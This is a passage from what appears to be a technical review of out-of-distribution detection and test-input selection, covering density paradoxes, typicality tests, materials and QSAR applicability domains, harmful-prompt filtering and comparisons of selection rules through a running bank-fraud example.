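Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the paradox would remain even with a perfect density estimate, although many researchers had blamed it on imperfect ones. A density depends on the coordinates used to record the data, so changing the coordinates can change how the same inputs rank by density.

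Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value has a density of 1 and none stands out. Now record the same events as Y = X². The change-of-variables formula gives

p(y) = 1 / (2√y)

An event with X = 0.1 becomes Y = 0.01, where the density is 5, and one with X = 0.9 becomes Y = 0.81, where the density is 0.56. If the testers label the 10% of events with the lowest density, they get every event with X above 0.9. If someone had recorded the square root of X instead, the density would be 2*y*, and the same rule would select every event with X below 0.1, even though the events are the same and both densities are exact.

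The bank would face this choice with its payment amounts. Under the distribution used for the flow, the density per euro is about 13 times lower at €300 than at €2. If the developers take the logarithm of the amount, as they often do, the density is instead about 12 times lower at €2 than at €300. The preprocessing therefore determines which of the two payments the testers label.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, an invertible function can turn any continuous distribution into a uniform one, where all densities are equal. Another invertible function can give every input any chosen density by changing only one feature. They propose that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of coordinates should not alter which inputs count as anomalies. Rules based on density violate this principle.

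One can accept the mathematics and still reject the principle. A developer may use logarithms because a jump from €10 to €20 matters about as much as one from €100 to €200, which is real knowledge about payments. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such knowledge explicitly. Testers cannot reasonably treat a low density in arbitrary coordinates as proof that an input is strange.

The argument applies only to continuous inputs. Renaming the levels of a categorical field does not change the probability of any combination, although merging levels does. The argument also does not apply to the ratio of two densities, because the volume term is the same in both and cancels.

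### The typical set

Suppose an input has 100 independent standard normal features. The density is highest when every feature is zero. A typical sample's squared distance from that peak is about 100, which lowers its log-density by 100/2, or 50 nats (units of natural logarithm). The density at the peak is therefore about 5 × 10²¹ times the density at a typical sample. Yet the chance that a sample falls within a distance of 5 from the peak is less than one in ten trillion, because the region near the peak has far less volume than the region farther out.

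Nearly all samples fall in a shell at a distance of about 10, where the log-density is close to its average. This region is the typical set. Its formal definition, as Le Lan and Dinh give it, covers sequences of *N* inputs that satisfy

|H + (1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)| ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy of the distribution, the average of −ln p over its own samples, and ε is a small tolerance. For the 100 features, H is 141.9 nats and the log-density at the peak is −91.9.

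*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test based on this idea. The test rejects an input if its log-density is far above or far below the values usual for the training distribution. In the example, 95% of ordinary inputs lie between 37 and 65 nats below the peak, so the test would reject an input only 10 nats below it. For a group of inputs, the test uses their average log-density, which varies less, so it can detect smaller differences. In the paper's experiments, the test succeeded on several of the dataset pairs that had caused trouble in 2018.

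The test still reduces each input to one number, and very different inputs can share that number. An input with one feature ten standard deviations from its mean and the other 99 exactly at theirs has a log-density 50 nats below the peak. It passes as typical, although a z-score on that one feature would flag it. A change of coordinates that makes the distribution uniform also defeats the test, because every input then has the average log-density and passes.

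### Entropy and the order of likelihoods

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the paradox through entropy. They start from an identity published by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the training distribution, Q the foreign one and *p* the fitted model. Then

E_P[ln p] − E_Q[ln p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side is how much higher the average log-density is for training-like inputs than for inputs from Q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is never negative. A good model makes KL(P‖p) small, so whether training-like inputs have the higher average depends on whether the misfit to Q outweighs any shortfall in Q's entropy relative to P's. In the example of the bland foreign inputs, each feature contributes a misfit of 0.318 and an entropy difference of −0.693,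 which add up to the −0.375 found earlier.

If low entropy causes the paradox, adding noise to the foreign images should remove it. Kim and Yoon tested this by training Glow on CIFAR-10 and on celebrities' faces, then adding random noise to the house numbers. Above a noise level of about 0.01, the AUROC for detecting them was close to 1. This experiment requires knowing which images are foreign, so Kim and Yoon also tried a version for unlabelled inputs. They used a separate network trained on ImageNet to compare each test image with the training images, added more noise to the less similar images, and then computed the density.

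The method worked, but the flow contributed little. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the foreign data, the AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the AUROC was 0.994. The similarity score alone, with no density estimate, reached 0.995, and they do not claim to beat it. The table also gives results for a second flow, ResFlow, on six of their ten pairs of datasets. "Typicality" compares an input's log-density with the average.

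| Training images | Foreign images | Low density | Typicality | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.03 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Typicality fixes the worst failures but does worse than chance when the training images are CIFAR-10 and the foreign images are faces. Low density also works fairly well on clothes and digits, a pair on which the 2018 flow model failed, so the paradox depends partly on the model and on how the images were prepared. The last column is the most useful for a tester selecting photographs, because a nearest-neighbour comparison in a good embedding did at least as well as either density score on every pair.

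### Why tables of data rarely show the paradox

Density estimates have a much better record on tabular data, such as payments, than on photographs. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained it on half of the normal records and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They ran 13 other detectors on the same data.

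The flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next best method and 0.801 for an isolation forest. It ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6%. More elaborate flows did no better overall. On these tabular datasets, low density alone beat the typicality test, a remedy designed for images, on every overall measure.

Kim, Phee and Yoon counted the paradox as having occurred only if most of the other detectors beat the flow, and all of those did so by a clear margin. No dataset met this definition at any of the thresholds they tried. The definition is demanding, since one narrow win rules the paradox out, but a simpler count also gives little evidence of it. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, about yeast proteins, where it was 0.465 and eight of the other 13 detectors were also below 0.5.

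They give two reasons for the difference from images. The first is dimension. If each feature contributes the same entropy shortfall, the total shortfall and the damage it does both grow with the number of features. In one experiment, they reduced images to a smaller number of independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and house numbers as the foreign data, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. This is a large improvement, but an AUROC below 0.5 means the two datasets were still ranked in the wrong order more often than the right one.

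The second reason is correlation. Neighbouring pixels have nearly equal values, so images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. The estimated ratio of occupied to total dimensions was at most 2% for four image collections and 39% to 81% for four tabular datasets given as examples. The ratio was below 50% for 82% of the 28 datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, but this figure is hard to interpret without the same percentage for the other 19 datasets.

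A third reason is probably the type of anomaly in the benchmark. A density score would usually rank the bland foreign inputs described earlier, which have half the usual spread, as more normal than the normal data in any number of dimensions. The AUROC would be 0.30 with one feature and 0.06 with six. The good results on ADBench therefore suggest that its anomalies are mostly scattered or displaced rather than bunched in the middle of the normal data. Fraud can take either form. A thief who empties an account leaves scattered, extreme payments, but a program that tests stolen cards with thousands of nearly identical small purchases may produce a dense cluster that a low-density rule ignores.

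Kim, Phee and Yoon chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on the labelled datasets, which is fair for a comparison, but a bank with few labels could not do this. Density estimates were also less reliable on embeddings than on tabular data. The flow beat the other deep detectors on nine of ten collections of image and text embeddings, but its AUROC ranged from 0.95 on CIFAR-10 to 0.58 on house numbers and 0.50 on film reviews.

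### "Trust The Typical" and language-model prompts

Language-model developers similarly cannot list every kind of harmful prompt in advance. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, instead model safe prompts and flag whatever deviates from them. They found that the 1,024-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts lie in a shell around their mean, at distances close to those theory predicts for a normal distribution. Mahalanobis distance from the safe prompts separated them from 2,000 toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance.

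The full method describes each prompt with 12 numbers instead of estimating density in the embedding space. Three text encoders each turn the prompt into a vector, and the method computes four quantities from each vector's nearest neighbours, such as whether the prompt lies within the neighbourhood of any safe prompt and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. It then fits either a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the data) to the numbers from safe prompts. Despite the paper's title, the mixture version is an ordinary low-density rule applied to 12 well-chosen features, and it does not use the two-sided typicality test. Two of the four quantities also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so the same prompt can score differently in different batches.

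After training on about 40,000 safe prompts, the method could catch 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval benchmark while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts. Google's Perspective API, the best of the other systems compared, flagged 52% of safe prompts at the same catch rate. Part of this advantage may come from differences in style rather than content, since the safe examples were instructions to an assistant and OffensEval consists of tweets.

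Harmful requests that were politely worded were harder to detect. On HarmBench, the two versions of the method had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.81, below the 0.89 of LlamaGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. On XSTest they had 0.68 and 0.58. On a benchmark of safe prompts that look dangerous, the method flagged 22% to 25% at the same 95% setting, and LlamaGuard flagged 15%. Like the €45 grocery fraud, a harmful request in ordinary language is typical in most respects, so a model of typical prompts will not pick it out unless the features capture what makes it harmful.

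### Low density and model error in materials science

None of these experiments measured whether a separate model makes more errors where the density is low. Schultz and colleagues did, for models that predict properties of materials. They scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and computed a kernel density estimate with a bump that falls to exactly zero at one bandwidth. Their score is

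d = 1 − f(x) / max f

where the maximum is the highest density at any training point. A score of 0 means that the input lies where the training data are densest, and a score of 1 means that no training point lies within one bandwidth.

They tested four kinds of model on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset. To obtain enough unfamiliar inputs, they grouped the data into clusters and held out whole clusters as well as random samples. They called a prediction reliable if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. The table gives results for random forests, which are large sets of decision trees. Average precision measures how well a low score *d* picks out the reliable predictions. A random ranking would get an average precision roughly equal to the share of reliable predictions, given in the second column.

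| Predicted property | Share of reliable predictions | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Energy needed for impurities to move through metals | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Strength of steel | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Artificial data | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The score was better than random for all 20 combinations of data and model, although the margin varied from 0.08 to 0.48. The link between *d* and error was clearer for groups than for single predictions. Schultz and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bins by *d*, and the typical error generally rose from one bin to the next. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single cut-off on *d* separated all the bins where the model did worse than guessing the mean from all the other bins. They chose each cut-off using the same bins they tested it on, and warn that this may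 overstate its accuracy.

For single predictions, the best cut-off was nearly always at or just below *d* = 1. This was close to a plain distance rule, with the bandwidth as the maximum distance to the nearest training point. All inputs with a score of exactly 1 are tied, so the score can't help choose among them if labels are scarce.

Schultz and colleagues describe four situations in which the method can fail. The model may have learned nothing, so its errors are large everywhere. Its uncertainty estimates may be poor, which undermines any attempt to predict where they can be trusted. The data may not contain distinct clusters, so holding some out does not produce unfamiliar inputs. Or there may be too many features for the density estimate. They tested the last case by adding features that did not improve the model. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.09 higher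 with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000. That drop is smaller than the box calculation might suggest, perhaps because this task required only a rough estimate of which inputs were far away.

The results are good evidence that models of this kind fail more often where training data are sparse. They probably overstate the benefit to a tester with production data, because holding out whole clusters makes unfamiliar inputs much more common than they usually are in use.

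*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) also suggests using a kernel density estimate when documenting industrial models. The estimate would mark the outer edge of the training data, as an alternative to setting an acceptable range for each sensor by hand. Density plots of the main features would then show how far each stress test departs from the training data, and gaps in the training data would suggest new tests. The worked example is a model that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank. The proposal is sensible for documentation, but a plot of one feature at a time cannot show an unusual combination of features, and the card relies on the stress tests to show whether the model fails on such inputs.

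### When to select by low density

The best argument for labelling low-density inputs is that the model had few nearby examples to learn from. With *n* training points, the expected number in a small neighbourhood is *n* times the density times the neighbourhood's volume. This argument also suggests using coordinates in which nearby inputs are likely to have similar correct answers. For payments, €10 and €12 are probably more alike in this respect than €1 and €3, so the logarithm of the amount is a better choice than the amount.

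Density is a sound criterion if the testers use a modest number of relevant features and check the estimate on held-out data. They should also sort some labelled inputs by density, as Schultz and colleagues did, and see whether errors rise as density falls. If errors do not rise, a better density estimate will not help find failures. If they do, the bank could use its 200 labels on a random sample of the 1% of weekly payments with the lowest density, which would also let it estimate the error rate for that whole group.

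The ratio of production density to training density shows what has changed since training, and low training density is the wrong criterion for this. In the earlier example of the faulty terminals, payments between €4,000 and €5,000 became three times as common in production, but their training density stayed the same. The ratio is also the same whether amounts are expressed in euros, cents or logarithms. Duarte and colleagues describe the standard way to obtain it without estimating either density, which is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of data apart and convert its output probabilities into a ratio. A high ratio would also pick out the card-testing program's thousands of identical purchases, which would never reach the top of a low-density list because they lie in a dense part of the training data.

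## Experiments on whether distant inputs are the ones models get wrong

Most experiments on distance scores measure how well they find inputs from another distribution, but testers looking for failures need a score that finds inputs the model gets wrong. The two tasks differ because models get some inputs right and some wrong both inside and outside the training distribution, as these payments show.

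| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the training data** | A €40 supermarket purchase passes as genuine, and it is | €45 of groceries bought with a stolen card passes as genuine |
| **Far from the training data** | A customer buys a €50,000 car, and the payment passes as genuine | A faulty terminal reports €45 as €4,500, and the classifier calls a genuine payment fraud |

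A distance rule selects payments that are far from the training data. How useful it is for finding failures depends on its precision, the share of selected payments that the model gets wrong, and its recall, the share of all the model's errors that the rule selects.

### How well distance finds foreign inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines why Mahalanobis distance on image classifiers' embeddings misses some foreign images. It uses four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three sets of foreign images: objects from other classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and nature photographs (iNaturalist).

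One reason is that the embeddings of ordinary and foreign images overlap. To measure this, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled embeddings of both kinds and tested it on new ones. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody has the foreign images in advance. The oracle still confused some images in the harder sets. The study treats the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no distance formula could remove. This is a little too strong, because a curved boundary might separate more images than the linear classifier's flat one, but it is a reasonable estimate. The overlap shrank slowly as networks got larger. Even for a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet, this error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

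The other reason is that most directions of an embedding are irrelevant to the difference between ordinary and foreign embeddings. These directions can hide the difference, just as 99 uninformative features hid a large change in one feature in an earlier calculation. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the ordinary and foreign embeddings together. They then recomputed the Mahalanobis distance on the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result, and the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

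Testers cannot reproduce this improvement, because choosing the directions required the foreign images. The directions also did not transfer between datasets. On one network, the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD made the distance significantly worse at detecting textures and nature photographs. Two published methods that try to discount irrelevant directions using only ordinary images gave little or no improvement on the transformers.

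A smaller experiment shows how overlap arises. The researchers trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training required it to tell cats from vehicles but not from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings fell almost entirely among the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Detectors trained only on ordinary inputs also face a theoretical limit. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers the favourable case in which the distributions of ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, so a perfect boundary exists. Without further assumptions, no method is guaranteed to get close to that boundary, however many ordinary inputs it is trained on, because infinitely many training distributions fit any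 finite sample. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two distributions, or if one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. If the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, there is a fixed limit on the number of samples needed.

With two or more features, the ordinary inputs must have a density as well as fill a convex region (one without holes or dents), and even then the number of samples needed has no fixed limit. None of these positive results covers the faulty terminals, because their €4,500 payments can look exactly like genuine ones. The theory also does not take into account the classes the model predicts, so a guarantee of detecting foreign inputs implies nothing about the model's errors.

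### Whether the "wrong question" matters to testers

The title of the 2025 study refers to the mismatch between what distance and uncertainty scores measure and whether an input came from another distribution. A distance score measures how far an input's embedding is from those of the training data, and an uncertainty score measures how unsure the model is about which label to give.

The study presents as much evidence against uncertainty scores as against distance. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifiers were often unsure about them even though they came from the training distribution. Uncertainty scores distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of out-of-distribution images.

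Testers instead need to know whether the model is likely to be wrong. The criticism applies in full to the dogs. The network can answer only "airplane", "cat" or "truck", so it misclassifies every dog, and distance hardly helps to find them. The criticism applies less to the photographs with several objects. They are false alarms for someone detecting foreign inputs, but a tester may well want them because the model has more than one plausible answer to choose from.

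Some missed detections are also harmless. In one experiment, uncertainty scores failed to distinguish SNLI sentence pairs from the Multi-NLI pairs used to train a language model. The task in both collections is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same three labels. The model may have labeled many of the SNLI pairs correctly, and the tester loses little by missing those.

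The study recommends deciding whether the aim is to detect changed inputs or to handle them well. A hospital usually wants a classifier that works on images from another hospital's machines, rather than one that merely flags them. Developers therefore design networks to ignore differences between machines, so these differences hardly show up in the embedding. To test whether a model works on images from a new scanner, a tester should select images by the scanner listed in their records, not by distance in the embedding.

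### Judging a score by the errors it catches

The argument for measuring errors directly dates back at least to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), in which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues applied it to runtime monitors, components that block a model's unsafe predictions while it is in use. They defined a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argued that a good monitor should reject inputs outside that scope, whatever distribution they came from.

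Guérin and colleagues tested whether distant inputs are the ones models get wrong, using three image collections, each paired with nine sets of foreign images. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by using the known origin of every image. For new classes, it missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of the scenarios (median recall below 0.93). It missed more in the scenarios with altered or adversarial images, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

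Those recall figures depend on how common the foreign images are. Suppose a model gets 5% of ordinary images and every new-class image wrong. If half of all images show new classes, a perfect detector of new-class images catches 95% of the errors. If only one image in 1,000 shows a new class, the detector catches 2%, because ordinary images then produce about 50 errors for each one from a new class. Production data are usually closer to the second case, so even a perfect detector of foreign inputs could miss most errors.

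Low precision matters less to a tester than to a monitor. In one example, brightening the images reduced accuracy by about 13%, but the model still got more than 80% right. A monitor that rejected all of these images would discard mostly correct predictions, but a tester who labelled 200 of them would find about 25 more errors than in 200 ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, and found that the rankings changed with the goal. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training embeddings, had the highest recall for errors but not for foreign images. Leaving out training images that the network got wrong raised the average recall of a simple version of this monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at 0.68. The same precaution makes sense for a distance rule, since otherwise a new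 input can be treated as familiar because it resembles a training input on which the model fails.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives evidence against relying on specialised scores. Across a realistic range of failures, none of the published methods it tested beat the simplest uncertainty score, which uses only the probability of the model's top answer. The simple score was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes, an important exception because a model can be very confident about an object whose class was not in its training data.

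Testers can combine the two kinds of score. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if the OOD score and the model's confidence each pass a threshold. The pair cannot do worse than either score alone on their main measure, because they choose the best thresholds on the evaluation data itself. Adding the OOD score to confidence helped a good deal when the foreign images were very different from the training data, and very little when they were similar.

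Li and colleagues also trained a second version of a network with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another. This version was better than the first at recognising handwritten digits as foreign but worse at ranking its own errors on ordinary photographs. A bank that chose between two distance scores by how well they detect payments foreign to the training data could likewise choose the one that finds fewer errors.

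### What chemical models gain by dropping distant predictions

Chemists often report how accuracy changes when they drop predictions outside a model's domain, which gives direct evidence about how distance relates to error. But in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, Evangelista and Papa (2025) found no stated domain for 32 of 86 models. Among the rest, leverage was the most common method for defining the domain.

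Kaya and Emre (2026), in *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity*, predicted how strongly compounds block an enzyme involved in blood clotting. Their hardest test used 1,038 compounds whose core structures were absent from the training data. They set the distance cut-off at the average nearest-neighbour distance in the training data plus three standard deviations, and 76 compounds fell outside it. R², the share of variation that the model explains, was 0.583 for all the compounds and 0.604 for those inside the cut-off. It was about zero for the 76 outside, so the model did no better on them than predicting their average.

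The sizes of the errors support testing distant inputs less strongly than that result does. The published figures imply a typical error of about 1.19 logarithmic units outside the domain and 0.93 inside, where one unit is a factor of ten in potency. The distant compounds made up 7.3% of the test set and contributed 11.5% of the total squared error. A tester who labelled only those compounds would find larger errors than average but miss the other 88.5% of the squared error.

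The table also includes models from *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* (Toma, Gadaleta and colleagues, 2018) that predict how much of a drug stays unbound in the blood.

| Model | Share of predictions kept | R², all predictions | R², predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition (Kaya and Emre) | 93% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Unbound drug, logarithmic scale (Toma and colleagues) | 98% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
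| Unbound drug, square-root scale | 87% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unbound drug, from text codes for structures | 77% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Unbound drug, bases only | 60% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unbound drug, neutral compounds only | 50% | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Dropping predictions raised R² every time, but usually by 0.05 or less. The large gain for neutral compounds required dropping half of the predictions. Toma and colleagues tried several ways of drawing the boundary and judged them partly by how much they improved accuracy, so some of the gain may come from picking the most favourable boundary. The models also used different kinds of boundary, some of which were not based on distance.

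The trend is clearer when researchers sort predictions by distance instead of drawing one boundary. Kaya and Emre divided their test compounds into four equal groups by similarity to the training data. R² was 0.26, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.75, from the least similar group to the most similar. *ToxLens* (2026), a set of models for several kinds of toxicity, averaged an AUROC of 0.77 in the most distant quarter and 0.86 in the most similar. The difference was large for one hormone-receptor test, where the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96, and modest for a test of genetic damage. *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance* likewise reports that rank correlation differed by about 0.17 between compounds inside and outside the domain.

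Unfamiliar chemicals reduce some models' accuracy more than others'. In *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction*, Zhu and Liu (2026) predicted how persistent fluorinated chemicals divide between soil and water, using a simple linear model on the embeddings of a large pretrained network. In a test on 42 chemicals, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the measured values. When the linear model was trained on 23 of the chemicals and tested on the other 19, whose chemistry was absent from training, the correlation was still 0.75, though 19 chemicals are too few for a precise figure. Models based on molecular fingerprints did much worse. For their main model, which predicts biological activity, Zhu and Liu still call for checking whether a chemical is close enough to the training data, because only 26% of the untested chemicals in the family are.

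Models can also fail close to the training data, where similar inputs have very different correct answers. Chemists call a pair of similar molecules with very different properties a property cliff. In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built test sets around such pairs and ran five models on them. In data on three quantum-chemical properties, errors were at least 15% higher in the regions with the steepest cliffs, even though the training data contained many molecules similar to the test molecules. A distance rule would rank many of these test molecules as safe.

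Hu and colleagues used the true properties of the test molecules to find the cliffs, which a tester with unlabelled data could not do. But the bank could roughly approximate this by selecting new payments whose nearest training payments include both frauds and genuine purchases. This method would be more likely than distance to select the €45 grocery fraud.

Distance is most useful where the model is confident and wrong. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) checked 18,992 computer-generated molecules to which its model had given a probability above 0.99. Between 7% and 44% of them fell outside the domain, depending on the cut-off. An uncertainty score would put these molecules near the bottom of a list of inputs to label, and nobody yet knows how many of the predictions are wrong. The domain filter also tended to keep the least novel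 molecules, so a tester interested in new kinds of input is more likely to find them among those it removes.

### Malformed inputs and inputs without a correct answer

Some distant inputs cannot test the model because they have no correct answer. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a dog at increasing brightness and ask whether the brightest version is still a picture of a dog. If a person cannot recognise the animal, it makes little sense to count the classifier's answer as an error.

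A reviewer therefore has to look at each selected input before anyone labels it, and preferably before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise it is tempting to call an embarrassing failure invalid. The appropriate test depends on what the reviewer finds:

- If the input is unusual but valid, such as the €50,000 car, it goes into the robustness test set with its correct label.
- If it is valid but outside the model's task, such as a traffic sign given to an animal classifier, the right behaviour is to refuse it or pass it to a person.
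- If it is corrupt, the testers should check whether the system detects the corruption and then repair the source.
- If experts disagree about the answer, the testers should record the disagreement instead of forcing a single label.

The faulty terminal is a harder case because the classifier received the wrong amount. The cardholder can confirm that the payment was genuine, so a correct label exists, but the classifier's output may have been reasonable for the amount it received. The error belongs in a test of the whole payment system, because the customer's card was still declined, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles real €4,500 purchases.

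These decisions can greatly change the measured error rate. Suppose 40 of 200 distant payments turn out to be corrupt, and the classifier gets 16 of the other 160 wrong. Its error rate on valid payments is 10%. If the testers count all the corrupt payments as errors, the rate becomes 28%. They should report the 40 corrupt payments separately, since a sudden increase in their number may be the most useful finding of the week.

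Corrupt inputs may also be missing from the distance ranking. Toma and colleagues excluded 23 of 512 compounds because their software could not calculate several descriptors. A payment without an amount or a merchant code also has no distance unless the software fills in the missing value, and the filled-in value may make the payment look ordinary. Testers should count such records and sample them separately.

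Inputs close to the training data can also have missing or unreliable answers. Kaya and Emre found 96 cases in which repeated measurements of the same compound differed by more than a factor of ten, and they left those measurements out. If they had kept one measurement from each case at random, an accurate prediction could have counted as a large error.

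## Experiments comparing selection rules under a fixed labelling budget

To compare distance from the training data with other selection rules, researchers give every rule the same unlabelled inputs and the same labelling budget, then count the model's errors among the inputs each rule selects. Some also test how useful the selected inputs are for estimating the model's accuracy and for retraining it.

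### The rivals to distance

The simplest uncertainty score is 1 minus the model's highest output probability. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a small margin means an unsure model. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, rises as the probabilities spread over more classes. DeepGini, a popular score in software testing, also measures this spread:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ p_c(x)²

Here p_c(x) is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. If a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, its DeepGini score is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 0.04.

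With three or more classes, these scores can rank inputs differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a margin of 0, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a margin of 0.25, so the first input is more uncertain by margin. Their DeepGini scores are 0.5 and 0.625, so the second is more uncertain by DeepGini. With two classes, all four scores give the same ranking because each depends only on how close the probabilities are to 50%, so the bank's testers could use any of them. The €45 grocery fraud would rank near the bottom if the classifier gave it a fraud probability of 0.1%, since its DeepGini score would be 0.002.

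Diversity rules select inputs that differ from one another. Some compare the inputs' embeddings. Others, called neuron coverage rules, count how many of the network's internal units the inputs activate. Clustering rules group similar inputs and take some from each group. Simple random sampling gives every input the same chance of selection and needs no score.

### Fifteen rules with the same budgets

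Zhang and colleagues compared 15 rules in 30 settings, each pairing a model with a test set. The models classified handwritten digits, Android apps (malicious or harmless) and film reviews (positive or negative), or predicted a car's steering angle. Thirteen settings used the original test data. In the other 17, half the inputs came from a shifted source, such as corrupted images, adversarial examples or apps from later years. The results are averages over budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, which gives a mean budget of 125 labels.

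In the 22 classification settings, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) found 105 errors on average, compared with 59 for DeepGini and 16 for random sampling. DSA was in the best statistical group in 21 of the 22 settings.

DSA was useless for estimating accuracy because it was so good at finding errors. About 84% of the inputs it selected were errors, and its estimates missed the true accuracy by 73 percentage points on average. DeepGini's estimates missed by 36 points and those from random sampling by 2.0. Chance alone explains the miss from random sampling, because with 125 random inputs and a true error rate of 10%, the average miss would be about 2.1 points.

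Zhang and colleagues recommend selecting diverse inputs to estimate accuracy. Estimates from their two best diversity rules were off by about 2.2 points, which is good but no better than random sampling, a far simpler method.

Retraining on the inputs DSA selected also gave the worst result, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The best rule, a form of neuron coverage, raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and DeepGini raised it by 3.6. DSA's average was negative because of two settings with Android apps from 2018 and 2019, where accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points. In the other 20 settings, it rose by about 2 points on average. For the apps, the researchers retrained each model on only the selected inputs, without the original training data, and the model had misclassified nearly every app DSA selected. Training on these apps alone may have made the models worse at classifying ordinary ones.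 That is probably not the whole explanation, because a diversity rule that found very few errors also lowered accuracy by about 14 points in each of these settings.

Many errors can also come from a few faults. Zhang and colleagues grouped the misclassified inputs into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained models on part of a cluster. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by an average of 67% to 87%, depending on the dataset, compared with 16% to 32% on other clusters. On the unaltered film reviews, DSA found about 120 errors in only about two clusters, while random sampling found 20 errors in about three. A tester who wanted to find the different ways the model fails would have learned more from the random sample.

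The best rule also depended on the task. DSA and the uncertainty scores require classes, so they do not apply to predicting steering angles. On that task, a neuron coverage rule found 66 errors on average, compared with 38 for random sampling. In the classification settings, the same rule found about 9, compared with 16 for random sampling.

The models were small, with between 7,206 and 19 million parameters, and the half-and-half mixtures contain far more unusual inputs than most production data. However, DSA also did best on most of the original test sets, and a check with larger budgets gave similar results. With an average of 750 labels on one set of film reviews, DSA found 610 errors, DeepGini 356 and random sampling 109. Pool size is a bigger difference from the bank's problem. The rules chose from pools of 5,614 to 25,000 inputs, whereas the bank has seven million payments a week,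 so near-copies could easily fill its top 200.

### Distance without the class boundary

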